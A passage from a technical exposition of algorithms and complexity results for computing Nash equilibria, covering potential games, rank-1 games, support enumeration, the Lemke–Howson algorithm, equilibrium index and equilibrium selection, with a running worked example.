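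The test for disguised zero-sum games also identifies two-player potential games. If the fixed number is positive instead of negative, the game has a potential, and each player's gain from a switch is a fixed multiple of the change in the potential. The running example fails this test too, and improving moves can cycle. From row 2, column 2, the row player moves to row 3 (payoff 5 to 6), the column player to column 1 (1 to 3), the row player to row 2 (0 to 2), and the column player back to column 2 (2 to 6). The row player could break the cycle by choosing row 1 at the third move.

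The best-known potential games are congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. In a congestion game, many drivers choose routes, and the delay on each road depends only on how many drivers use it. Let d(k) be the delay on a road with k drivers. Each road contributes d(1) + d(2) + … + d(k) to a sum over all roads. When a driver leaves a road that had k drivers, the sum loses that road's d(k), which is the delay the driver escapes. When the driver joins another road, the sum gains the delay the driver now faces there. The sum therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's travel time, so minus the sum is a potential.

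In a two-player game with a potential, the m × n payoff table has only mn cells, so improving moves must stop within mn − 1 steps. Checking every cell for a pure equilibrium is just as easy. With fifty drivers and two routes each, there are more than 10¹⁵ combinations of routes. A potential still guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists, but Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar showed in 2004 that in some congestion games, every sequence of improving moves from certain starting points is exponentially long.

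### Zero-sum games on a network

A polymatrix game is a network of two-player games. Each player chooses one action, uses it against every neighbour, and receives the sum of the payoffs. Goldberg notes that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general. However, *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, showed that solving one linear program is enough to find an equilibrium if the players' payoffs add up to zero for every combination of actions.

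The program has the players' mixed strategies y and a number wᵢ for each player i as its unknowns:

minimise the sum of the wᵢ subject to wᵢ ≥ player i's expected payoff from action s against y, for every player i and action s.

The constraints are linear because each of a player's games involves only one neighbour, so the expected payoff never multiplies two neighbours' probabilities. As with two players, the actual payoffs sum to zero, so the sum of the wᵢ is at least the sum of the regrets. The sum of the wᵢ is therefore never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees that zero is attainable, and Cai and colleagues also prove this from linear programming duality alone.

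The whole game can be zero-sum even if the individual two-player games are not. Suppose several evaders each choose an exit, and several inspectors each check one exit in their own area. If an evader meets an inspector, the inspector wins 1, and if not, the evader wins 1. The payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, so the whole game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. But the payoffs between one evader and one inspector add up to 1 if the evader picks an exit in that inspector's area, and to 0 otherwise.

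A game with many players has too many combinations of actions to check the total payoff for each one. Cai and colleagues instead check that the total never changes when a single player switches actions. The change is a linear function of the other players' mixed strategies, so the check takes one linear program for each player and pair of actions.

Some convenient properties of two-player zero-sum games, such as each player getting the same payoff in every equilibrium, can fail when more than two players play zero-sum games in pairs. Suppose a and b play matching pennies for a stake of 1, b and c do the same, and a can only show heads. The first-named player in each pair wants the coins to match, and b must show the same side to both opponents. If c shows heads, b's total payoff is 0 whichever side b shows. There is one equilibrium in which b shows tails and another in which b tosses the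 coin. The payoffs to a, b and c are −1, 0 and 1 in the first, and all 0 in the second.

### Games of rank one

The rank of a two-player game is the matrix rank of A + B. Zero-sum games have rank 0. In a game of rank 1, every entry of A + B is a product aᵢbⱼ of one number for the row and one for the column. The troublesome term xᵀ(A + B)y in the quadratic program then becomes a single product, (xᵀa)(bᵀy).

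*Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* solves these games by guessing the value λ of xᵀa. If the guess is right, the column player's expected payoff from column j is λbⱼ − (xᵀA)ⱼ. Subtracting λbⱼ from the row player's payoffs in column j makes the game zero-sum, so we can solve it with a linear program. If the solution x satisfies xᵀa = λ, then x is part of an equilibrium of the original game. Otherwise we adjust the guess and try again.

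The running example has rank 2, but its rank drops to 1 if we subtract 5, 11 and 7 from the column player's payoffs in rows 1, 2 and 3. The sum of the two matrices is then [1 0; −7 0; −4 0], so a = (1, −7, −4) and b = (1, 0). (The same trick works whenever one player has only two actions.) Since xᵀa is an average of 1, −7 and −4, it lies between −7 and 1.

The first guess is the midpoint, λ = −3, which gives the zero-sum game [6 3; 5 5; 3 6]. The row player should always play row 2, so xᵀa = −7 and the guess is too high. The next guess is λ = −5, halfway between −7 and −3. It gives the zero-sum game [8 3; 7 5; 5 6], whose solution is x = (0, 1/3, 2/3) and y = (1/3, 2/3). Then xᵀa = −5, which matches the guess, so (x, y) is the lower mixed equilibrium. The other two equilibria correspond to λ = −3/5 and λ = 1.

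Halving the interval works because the solutions of the zero-sum games form a connected path as λ varies. If xᵀa is at least λ at one end of an interval and at most λ at the other, they are equal somewhere in between. The path changes direction at finitely many values of λ, and these values cannot be extremely close together when the payoffs are fractions with few digits. The number of halvings is therefore polynomial, and each takes at most four linear programs.

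Finding one equilibrium of a rank-1 game is fast, but listing all of them can take exponential time. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* constructs n-by-n games of rank 1 with 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, which is more than a billion for n = 30.

Rescaling can reveal low rank in larger games too. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) describes a way to look for an equivalent game of lower rank. According to *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (2019), such changes can turn a game into an equivalent one of rank 1 only if γA + B has rank at most 3 for some positive γ.

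### Where the easy cases end

The guessing method can fail at rank 2, because fixing λ then leaves a game of rank 1, which may have several disconnected equilibria, so xᵀa can jump past λ without equalling it. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* gives a 2-by-2 example in which the first halving can discard the only correct value of λ.

Mehta proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard for games of rank 3 or more. The proof turns a fixed-point problem with k coordinates into a game of rank k + 1. The fixed-point problem is already PPAD-hard with two coordinates, though binary search solves it with one. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* cites a 2019 paper in which Chen and Paparas claim that rank-2 games are hard too.

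Low rank still helps if a small error is acceptable. For any fixed rank, a method by Kannan and Theobald finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. Mehta's result was the first to show that a problem with such an approximation method can be PPAD-hard to solve exactly. Exact solutions are also easy to find if *one* player's payoff matrix has low rank by itself, whatever the other player's matrix is.

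Games with very simple payoff tables can still be hard to solve. In a win-lose game, every payoff is 0 or 1. A game is k-sparse if each row and each column of each player's matrix has at most k nonzero entries. Researchers had known since the 2000s that 2-sparse win-lose games have a polynomial-time algorithm, and that 10-sparse games with more varied payoffs are PPAD-hard. For win-lose games, the best hardness result needed about log n nonzero entries per row and column. Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) closed the gap in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* by proving that even 3-sparse win-lose games are PPAD-hard.

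Their proof starts from polymatrix games in which each player's payoff depends on at most two others. It converts each one into a 3-sparse two-player game with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 8, then removes the large payoffs in stages. To remove an 8, for instance, it replaces one column with several, chosen so that in equilibrium one of the new columns has exactly twice the probability of another. A payoff of 4 in the more likely column then has the same effect as the old payoff of 8.

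Each stage makes the proof more sensitive to error, so the final result covers only errors of around 1/n¹⁷ in a game with n actions per player. For a fixed error such as 0.01, polynomial-time methods exist for games of any fixed sparsity.

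## Exact methods for two players

Many two-player games pass none of the checks in the previous section and need a general solver. The two classical exact methods are support enumeration, which tries pairs of supports until one yields an equilibrium, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which follows a path much like those in End-of-Line. If the payoffs are fractions, both can return the equilibrium probabilities as exact fractions. Each method takes exponential time on some games, including some that the other solves quickly.

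### Support enumeration

Support enumeration tries a pair of supports and uses the support condition to find the probabilities. The supported rows must have equal payoffs, which gives linear equations for the column player's probabilities, and the same condition on the supported columns gives equations for the row player's. The method solves these equations, then checks that no probability is negative and that no action outside the supports earns more.

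In the running example, suppose we guess that an equilibrium uses rows 2 and 3 and both columns. The two rows give player 1 the same payoff if 2y₁ + 5y₂ = 6y₂, and since y₁ + y₂ = 1, this gives y = (1/3, 2/3). The columns give player 2 the same payoff if 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 6x₂ + x₃, which gives x = (0, 1/3, 2/3). Against y, rows 2 and 3 both give 4 and row 1 gives 3, so the guess is correct and (x, y) is the lower mixed equilibrium.

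Now suppose we guess rows 1 and 3 instead. As we saw earlier, row 2 earns more at y = (1/2, 1/2), the only point where they tie. The equations for x fail as well. They require 3x₁ + 3x₃ = 2x₁ + x₃, so x₁ = 2 and x₃ = −1, which are not probabilities. (Column 1 is better than column 2 against both rows, so no mixture of the two rows can make the columns equal.)

The example has 21 pairs of supports, but we only need to test the nine in which both supports have the same size. This shortcut works for any *nondegenerate* game, in which no mixed strategy that uses k actions has more than k best responses among the opponent's actions. In an equilibrium (x, y), every action in the support of x is a best response to y. By nondegeneracy, y has no more best responses than actions in its support, so the support of x is no larger than the support of y. By the same argument with the players exchanged,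 the support of y is no larger than that of x, so the two have equal size.

A game with payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution is almost certainly nondegenerate. With two columns, for example, the column player has only one probability to choose. One choice can make two rows tie for best, but a third row would tie with them only by coincidence.

An m-by-n game has C(m + n, n) − 1 pairs of supports of equal size, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Any choice of n of the m + n actions that contains k rows leaves out k columns, and those k rows and k columns form a pair. Subtracting 1 removes the case k = 0. A 20-by-20 game has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ pairs, and a computer that tests a million a second would need 38 hours to test them all. For a 30-by-30 game, it would need about 3,700 years.

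### Labels

Many of these pairs fail because the actions in a support all earn the same but some other action earns more. In 1974, Lloyd Shapley described a way of labelling strategies that includes the requirement that no other action earns more. Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, explains the labelling with a game that differs from the running example only in two of the column player's payoffs.

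The three rows have labels 1, 2 and 3, and the two columns have labels 4 and 5. A strategy has the labels of the player's own actions that it does not use and of the opponent's actions that are best responses to it. For example, always playing row 1 has labels 2 and 3, because it does not use those rows, and label 4, because the first column is the best response to it.

A pair (x, y) is an equilibrium exactly when every label appears on x or y. If a label were missing, a player would be playing the corresponding action with positive probability even though it is not a best response, which cannot happen in an equilibrium.

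In a nondegenerate 3-by-2 game, no x has more than three labels and no y has more than two. In an equilibrium, x and y together must have all five labels, so x must have exactly three and y exactly two. Only four of the column player's strategies have two labels.

| y | Labels of y | Labels that x must have | x with those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | (4/5, 1/5, 0) |
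| (1/3, 2/3) | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 1) | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 | None |

The row player has two more strategies with three labels. The strategy (0, 1, 0) has labels 1, 3 and 5, and (0, 0, 1) has labels 1, 2 and 4. Neither is part of an equilibrium, because no y has all the labels it lacks, so the game has exactly three equilibria.

### Best-response polytopes

To find these points by computer, it helps to drop the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Instead, we scale each strategy so that the opponent can earn at most 1 against it. In the running example, the row player's scaled strategies satisfy

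3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1, 2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, and x₁, x₂, x₃ ≥ 0,

and the column player's satisfy

3y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 1, 2y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ 1, 6y₂ ≤ 1, and y₁, y₂ ≥ 0.

The two sets of inequalities describe polytopes P and Q respectively, which are bounded shapes with flat sides. Each inequality gives one side and has one label, and a point has that label when the inequality holds with equality. The corners are the points of P with three labels and the points of Q with two.

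To turn a corner back into a mixed strategy, we divide it by the sum of its coordinates. The coordinates of the corner (0, 1/8, 1/4) of P sum to 3/8, so it represents the mixed strategy (0, 1/3, 2/3). The reciprocal of the sum, 8/3, is the column player's payoff. The scaling works only if the payoff from a best response is always positive. We can ensure this by adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, which doesn't change the equilibria.

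Listing all the corners and matching their labels is called vertex enumeration, and the QuantEcon routine in the first section uses it. According to von Stengel, the method reduces the number of cases in an n-by-n game from about 4ⁿ to at most about 2.6ⁿ, which is still exponential.

### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

Lemke and Howson published a method in 1964 that finds one equilibrium without listing the corners. It moves along the edges of the two polytopes, alternating between them.

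The starting point is x = (0, 0, 0) and y = (0, 0). This pair has all five labels because it uses no actions, but it does not represent a pair of strategies, so we call it the artificial equilibrium. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose any label and drop it, by moving away from the side that carries it, along an edge, to the next corner.
2. The new corner has one new label. If it is the label dropped at the start, stop.
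3. Otherwise the new label is a duplicate, because the other polytope's current corner also has it. Drop it there, move along the edge to the next corner, and return to step 2.

Here is the complete path in the running example if we drop label 2 first.

| Step | Label dropped | New corner | Label picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | x = (0, 1/6, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | y = (0, 1/6) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | x = (0, 1/8, 1/4) | 4 |
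| 4 | 4 | y = (1/12, 1/6) | 2 |

In step 1, x₂ rises from zero to 1/6, where it reaches the side of P on which 2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ = 1, so column 2 is the best response to row 2. In step 2, y₂ rises to 1/6, where 6y₂ ≤ 1 becomes an equality because row 3 is the best response to column 2.

In step 3, x₃ rises while x keeps labels 1 and 5, so x₁ stays at zero and 6x₂ + x₃ stays at 1. It rises until 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 binds at x₃ = 1/4, where the two columns have equal payoffs. In step 4, y₁ rises while 6y₂ stays at 1, until 2y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ 1 binds at y₁ = 1/12. Row 2 is then a best response again, which restores label 2 and ends the path. Dividing each corner's coordinates by their sum gives x = (0, 1/3, 2/3) and y = (1/3, 2/3), the lower mixed equilibrium.

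Each step is a pivot, the same operation as in the simplex method for linear programs. The two methods differ only in how they choose the next variable to raise. The simplex method picks one that improves the objective. Lemke–Howson has no objective, so the duplicate label determines the next variable.

Dropping a different label first may lead to a different equilibrium. In the example, dropping label 1, 3 or 4 at the artificial equilibrium leads to the pure equilibrium in two or three steps, and dropping label 5 leads to the lower mixed equilibrium in four. No label dropped there leads to the upper mixed equilibrium. But the algorithm can also start at an equilibrium it has already found, and dropping label 2 at the pure equilibrium leads to the upper mixed one in two steps.

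Restarting in this way does not always find every equilibrium. Von Stengel cites a 3-by-3 game by Robert Wilson in which every path from the artificial equilibrium leads to the same equilibrium, while the other two are connected only to each other. *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) proves that these paths can fail to reach some equilibria even in games of rank 1.

### Why the number of equilibria is odd

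Suppose the game is nondegenerate. Choose a label, say label 2, and consider all the pairs of corners that have every label except possibly that one.

- If a pair also has label 2, there is one way to leave it, by dropping label 2.
- If a pair lacks label 2, then its five labels include exactly one duplicate. There are two ways to leave it, by dropping the duplicate in P or by dropping it in Q.

These moves connect the pairs into paths and cycles, and the ends of the paths are the pairs that have all the labels. As in End-of-Line, the number of ends is even. One end is the artificial equilibrium and the rest are the Nash equilibria, so the number of Nash equilibria is odd. In the running example, one path joins the artificial equilibrium to the lower mixed equilibrium, and another joins the pure equilibrium to the upper mixed one.

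Like the walk in the proof of Sperner's lemma, the algorithm can never return to an earlier pair, so its path must end, and the endpoint is a Nash equilibrium. This proves Nash's theorem for nondegenerate two-player games without any fixed-point theorem. The algorithm resembles End-of-Line because it was one of the inspirations for PPAD, as Savani and von Stengel note in *Unit Vector Games* (2015).

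### The index of an equilibrium

The paths also have a direction. Each equilibrium of a nondegenerate game has an index of +1 or −1. The artificial equilibrium has index −1 by convention, and the two ends of every path have opposite indices, whichever label may be missing. Half of the ends therefore have index +1 and half have −1, so the indices of the Nash equilibria, which exclude the artificial one, add up to +1.

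Von Stengel defines the index by the sign of a determinant. Let A′ and B′ be the parts of the payoff matrices that belong to the supports, which have k actions each. If best responses always earn a positive amount, the definition reduces to

index = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ × the sign of (det A′ × det B′).

| Equilibrium | k | det A′ | det B′ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| Upper mixed | 2 | 9 | 14 | −1 |
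| Lower mixed | 2 | 12 | −16 | +1 |

A program can use similar determinants to work out which way is forward at any point along a path, without a record of where the path began. End-of-Line requires this, so the construction directly proves that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD.

As payoffs change gradually, equilibria usually appear and disappear in pairs with opposite indices. Suppose we raise the column player's payoff at row 1, column 2 from 2 to t. In the upper mixed equilibrium (index −1), the probability of row 1 becomes 4/(7 − t), which reaches 1 at t = 3. Above t = 3, both this equilibrium and the pure one (index +1) are gone, and only the lower mixed one is left.

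*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) also reviews two results on what the index means for players. In a nondegenerate two-player game, an equilibrium has index +1 exactly when adding actions that are inferior replies at that equilibrium can make it the game's only equilibrium. Under a broad class of processes by which players adjust their strategies, an isolated equilibrium can attract nearby play only if its index is +1, though an index of +1 does not guarantee that it will.

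### Games with ties

At t = 3 the altered game is degenerate, because two columns are best responses to the pure strategy row 1. Row 1 forms an equilibrium with every y that gives column 1 a probability of at least 2/3, so there are infinitely many equilibria. Most of them have supports of one row and two columns, so testing only supports of equal size would miss them.

A full search of a degenerate game must check all pairs of supports. The equations for a pair may have many solutions, but as Goldberg notes, a linear program can find an equilibrium once we know the supports. A finite list is enough to describe the infinitely many equilibria. In this game, the list is row 1 paired with (1, 0), row 1 paired with (2/3, 1/3), and the lower mixed equilibrium. Mixing the two column strategies paired with row 1 gives all the other equilibria.

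Ties cause a different problem for the Lemke–Howson algorithm. If an edge reaches two sides of a polytope at once, it gains two labels, and the next step is ambiguous. The remedy is to change the right-hand sides of the inequalities from 1 to 1 + ε, 1 + ε², 1 + ε³ and so on, with ε too small to matter except in a tie. A program can do this symbolically, without choosing a value for ε. The path is then unique and still ends at an equilibrium of the original game.

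Kontogiannis and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a game is degenerate is NP-complete, so testing beforehand is not practical in general. Using the tie-breaking rule every time is safer.

### Exponentially long paths

Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, gave the first proof that the Lemke–Howson algorithm can be slow for every choice of the first label, four decades after the algorithm was introduced. For every even d, they constructed d-by-d games in which all 2d paths from the artificial equilibrium are exponentially long. The length of the longest path grows in proportion to 2.06ᵈ, and that of the shortest in proportion to 1.43ᵈ.

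In their 6-by-6 game, the longest path has 88 steps and the shortest has 16. The paths in each game consist of copies of paths from smaller games, so their lengths follow the Fibonacci numbers. By the formulas in the paper, even the shortest path in the 100-by-100 game has about 10¹⁶ steps.

These games are trivial for support enumeration because each has only one equilibrium, which uses every action, and there is only one pair of full supports to test. Savani and von Stengel therefore also constructed d-by-2d games that are hard for both methods. In every equilibrium of these games, the column player uses exactly d of the 2d columns, but only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of d columns occur in an equilibrium. If the columns are in random order, support enumeration tests about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ sets on average, and the Lemke–Howson paths are still exponentially long.

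*Unit Vector Games* gives a simpler construction with m rows and 3m columns, in which each column of the row player's matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. On these games, the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes at least on the order of 1.25ᵐ steps. Testing sets of m columns at random takes on the order of 3.9ᵐ/√m tries, and a search that exploits the pattern of the 1s takes about 1.73ᵐ.

### No shortcut to the end of the path

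A long path would matter less if we could find where it ends without following it. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding any of the equilibria that the Lemke–Howson algorithm could return is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, so a fast way to find one of these equilibria would also give a fast way to solve every NP problem, including satisfiability.

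Their proof starts from a stricter version of End-of-Line, in which the only correct answer is the end of the path that begins at the string of zeros. An end is easy to recognise, but there is no obvious way to check that it lies on the right path. They encode this path in a game so that the algorithm has to follow it. Since the algorithm may drop any label first, they put two copies of the game inside a larger one. At least one copy does not contain the dropped label, and the result in that copy gives the end of the path.

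This does not make it PSPACE-hard to find some equilibrium, because other equilibria may be easier to find. But the algorithm solves a harder problem than finding an arbitrary equilibrium. Since it starts at index −1, it always returns an equilibrium of index +1. Kontogiannis and colleagues proved in September 2026 that finding any equilibrium of index +1 in a nondegenerate game is PPADS-complete.

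PPADS is like PPAD, except that only the final vertex of a path counts as an answer. In the three-bit graph from the section on hardness, 011 and 111 would still be correct, but 010 would not, because a path starts there. Every problem in PPAD is also in PPADS. Nobody knows whether the reverse is true, so requiring index +1 may make the problem harder.

One half of the proof uses the Lemke–Howson paths, which run from index −1 to index +1. The other half takes an arbitrary graph of paths and draws it inside a square. Where two paths cross, it rejoins the four pieces so that they no longer cross. This can change which start leads to which end, but it doesn't add or remove starts or ends, and any end is a correct answer. The proof then constructs a continuous map of the square to itself, with a fixed point of index +1 at each end and one of index −1 at each start except the given one. The rest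 of the proof turns this map into a game while preserving the signs of the indices.

The result also answers Daskalakis's 2019 question of whether any natural problem is PPADS-complete without a circuit or computer program in its input, since the input here is just two payoff matrices.

### Integer programming

Another way to search through the supports is to leave the work to an integer programming solver. An integer program is a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each row i, we add an unknown bᵢ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

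xᵢ ≤ bᵢ and r − (Ay)ᵢ ≤ U(1 − bᵢ).

Here r is at least the row player's expected payoff from every row, and U is the difference between the row player's highest and lowest payoffs. If bᵢ = 0, the first constraint means that row i has probability zero. If bᵢ = 1, the second constraint means that row i earns r and is therefore a best response. With similar constraints for the columns, the solutions are exactly the equilibria.

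The solver fixes some of these unknowns and lets the others take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. If the linear program has no solution, the solver can discard every combination that includes the fixed values. In the running example, setting b₁ = b₃ = 1 requires rows 1 and 3 to tie for best, but row 2 earns more whenever they tie. The solver can rule out all eight combinations of the other three unknowns at once.

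This approach still takes exponential time in the worst case. Its main advantage is that we can add an objective, such as maximizing total payoff, or a condition the equilibrium must meet. With the other methods, we would first have to list every equilibrium.

### Typical games

Games with random payoffs are much easier than the worst cases. *An experimental analysis of Lemke-Howson algorithm* (2008) reports that on uniformly random games, the number of steps grows roughly like a polynomial of degree 7 in the size of the game. That was fast enough to solve games with up to a few hundred actions per player. But doubling the size multiplies the number of steps by about 128 and makes each step slower, so a computer 128 times as fast still could not solve games twice as large in the same time.

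Much of this computation results from a bad choice of the first label. The same paper tests a modified algorithm meant to reduce the effect of such a choice. On random games, its number of steps grew only linearly, and it solved games much larger than 1,000 by 1,000 in a reasonable time.

Support enumeration also works well on large random games if it starts with small supports, because nearly all of these games have an equilibrium with small supports (the result by Bárány, Vempala and Vetta from the previous section). A 100-by-100 game has 10,000 pairs of single actions and about 24.5 million pairs of supports with two actions each. Testing all of these takes about 25 seconds at a million pairs a second, but there are about 10⁵⁹ pairs of equal-sized supports in total. Finding *all* the equilibria of a large random game is infeasible because their expected number grows exponentially with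 the number of actions.

But games with random payoffs are only one kind of typical game, and other kinds may have no equilibrium with small supports. In *Unit Vector Games*, Savani and von Stengel describe *permutation games*, in which each player picks a number from 1 to n. The row player earns 1 for matching the column player's number, and the column player earns 1 for choosing a particular reply to the row player's number. Each number is the reply to exactly one number, which may be itself. If the replies form a single cycle through all n numbers, which happens with probability 1/n in a random permutation game, then in the only equilibrium both players choose every number with equal probability. A search that starts with small supports takes exponential time to find this equilibrium. The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds it in the fewest possible steps by adding the numbers in the cycle to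 the supports one after another.

Adding a little random noise to the payoffs does not make hard games easy, at least when the noise is very small. This follows from the result, discussed in the section on hardness, that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete when ε is one over a polynomial in the number of actions. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) takes this result as its starting point. For linear programs, by contrast, a little noise is enough to make a version of the simplex method fast on average.

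Suppose we add noise that changes every payoff in a game by at most σ. This changes each player's regret by at most 2σ, so an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-equilibrium of the original. Suppose also that some method could solve noisy games in expected time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/σ. We could then find an ε-equilibrium of any game by adding noise with σ = ε/2 and solving the noisy game. With ε set to one over a polynomial, this would give a fast randomised method for every problem in PPAD. The argument doesn't apply to fully random games, because nothing of an original hard game is left in them.

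### Choosing a method

After the checks in the previous section, the choice depends mainly on whether one equilibrium is enough.

| What is needed | Method | Practical size |
|---|---|---|
| All equilibria | Vertex or support enumeration | About 15 actions per player |
| One equilibrium | Small supports first, then Lemke–Howson | A few hundred actions per player |
| An equilibrium with a particular property | Integer programming | Varies greatly between games |

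The limit of 15 actions comes from von Stengel, who gave it in 2021 for a web-based solver that lists all equilibria, including the infinite sets in degenerate games. Larger games usually have too many corners to list. Path lengths in the Lemke–Howson algorithm can differ greatly between first labels, so it is sensible to run several in parallel and stop when one finishes. The algorithm is still a standard choice in applied work such as *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* (2026).

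Gambit, a maintained open-source package for game theory, implements vertex enumeration and a method of the Lemke–Howson type for two-player games, as well as methods for games with more players. QuantEcon's Python library implements support enumeration, vertex enumeration and Lemke–Howson.

Rounding errors can build up because each pivot uses the results of the previous one. Savani and von Stengel report numerical difficulties of this kind with their own hard games. A solver that uses exact fractions or whole numbers avoids rounding errors but runs more slowly. If a solver uses floating-point arithmetic, it is worth checking both players' regrets at the end.

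## Choosing among several equilibria

As we saw, two players who compute different equilibria can end up far from any equilibrium. This can happen even if both use the Lemke–Howson algorithm. In the running example, if the row player starts by dropping label 2 and the column player starts by dropping label 4, the row player finds the lower mixed equilibrium and the column player finds the pure one. The row player's expected payoff is then 2/3, although playing row 1 would have given 3. The column player's expected payoff is 8/3, less than the 3 from the pure equilibrium.

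The same mismatch occurs if each player picks the equilibrium that gives them the highest payoff. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

A player who is unsure which equilibrium strategy the opponent will play may do best with a strategy that belongs to no equilibrium. Suppose the row player thinks there is a 70% chance that the column player will use (1/3, 2/3) and a 30% chance of column 1. Row 1 and the lower mixed strategy both earn 3 on average. Always playing row 2 earns 3.4, although the row player does not choose row 2 with certainty in any equilibrium of this game.

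### Hard questions about particular equilibria

The problem would go away if we could show that a game has only one equilibrium, or find the one that everybody likes best. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that many such tasks are NP-hard, even with two players. It is NP-hard to decide:

- whether a game has more than one equilibrium
- whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a certain payoff
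- whether some equilibrium uses certain actions, or avoids them
- whether some equilibrium uses at most, or at least, a certain number of actions per player.

Finding an equilibrium in which players use few actions is hard even in zero-sum games. Most of these questions become easy for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player, because linear inequalities describe the full set of correlated equilibria.

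Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, gave one construction that covers most of the list. It turns a logical formula into a two-player game that has an extra equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of literals (a variable or its negation), at least one of which must be true. Take this formula with two variables:

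(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂).

The formula is true when both variables are true or both are false. In the game, the two players have the same actions: one for each literal, one for each variable, one for each clause, and a default. With n variables, a player's payoffs are as follows.

| Own action | Opponent plays a literal | Opponent plays a variable or clause | Opponent plays the default |
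|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1, or −2 if the two literals contradict each other | −2 | −2 |
| Variable | 2, or 2 − n if the literal belongs to this variable | −2 | −2 |
| Clause | 2, or 2 − n if the literal is in this clause | −2 | −2 |
| Default | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both players choosing the default is always an equilibrium, and it gives them 0 each. A short argument rules out mixing the default with other actions, so any other equilibrium must leave it out entirely. In such an equilibrium, each player must earn at least 1, or the default would be better. Their payoffs add up to 2 only if both choose literals that don't contradict each other, so they can use no other actions.

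The variable actions force the players to cover every variable. If a player gave the two literals of some variable a combined probability below 1/n, the opponent could earn more than 1 by choosing that variable. Each variable therefore gets exactly 1/n, and both players must put it on the same literal to avoid contradictions. The literals they play form a truth assignment. If this assignment leaves a clause unsatisfied, a player can earn 2 by choosing that clause, so the strategies are not an equilibrium. If it satisfies every clause, no action earns more than 1, and we have an equilibrium.

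Our formula gives a game with nine actions per player and three equilibria. In the first, both players mix evenly between x₁ and x₂. In the second, they mix evenly between the negations of x₁ and x₂, and in the third, both choose the default. If we add the clauses (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂), no assignment satisfies the formula, and only the default equilibrium remains.

We could therefore solve satisfiability quickly if we had a fast way to tell whether a game has a second equilibrium, whether some equilibrium has a total payoff of 2, or whether some equilibrium avoids the default. This is consistent with the earlier argument that finding *an* equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard, since a solver may always return the default, which gives no information about the formula. Counting the equilibria is harder in theory, because their number is the number of satisfying assignments plus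 one.

Conitzer and Sandholm's *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* gives a later version in which the default equilibrium's payoff is a tiny fraction of the others', so no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total payoff unless P equals NP.

Testing uniqueness remains hard even when small regrets are tolerated. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows this for three-player games in which two teammates face an adversary. When ε is one over a polynomial, it is NP-hard to distinguish games whose ε-equilibria are all close together from games that have two ε-equilibria far apart.

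### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Players who know every equilibrium still need a way to agree on one. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of how to choose. One of its criteria is payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that every player prefers to the alternative. This criterion cannot decide between the pure and lower mixed equilibria of the running example, because the players disagree about which is better. It is also NP-hard to apply in general, since in the games built from formulas it would pick a satisfying assignment whenever one exists.

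Risk dominance compares equilibria by how much the players would lose if they had misjudged each other. The two criteria disagree in this stag hunt from van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002).

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Payoff dominance selects stag, because each player earns 4 there and only 2 at hare. But a player who expects the other to hunt stag with probability p earns 4p from stag and 2 + p from hare, so stag is better only if p is above 2/3. In a two-by-two game, risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Each player loses 1 by deviating from stag and 2 by deviating from hare, so the products are 1 and 4, and risk dominance selects hare.

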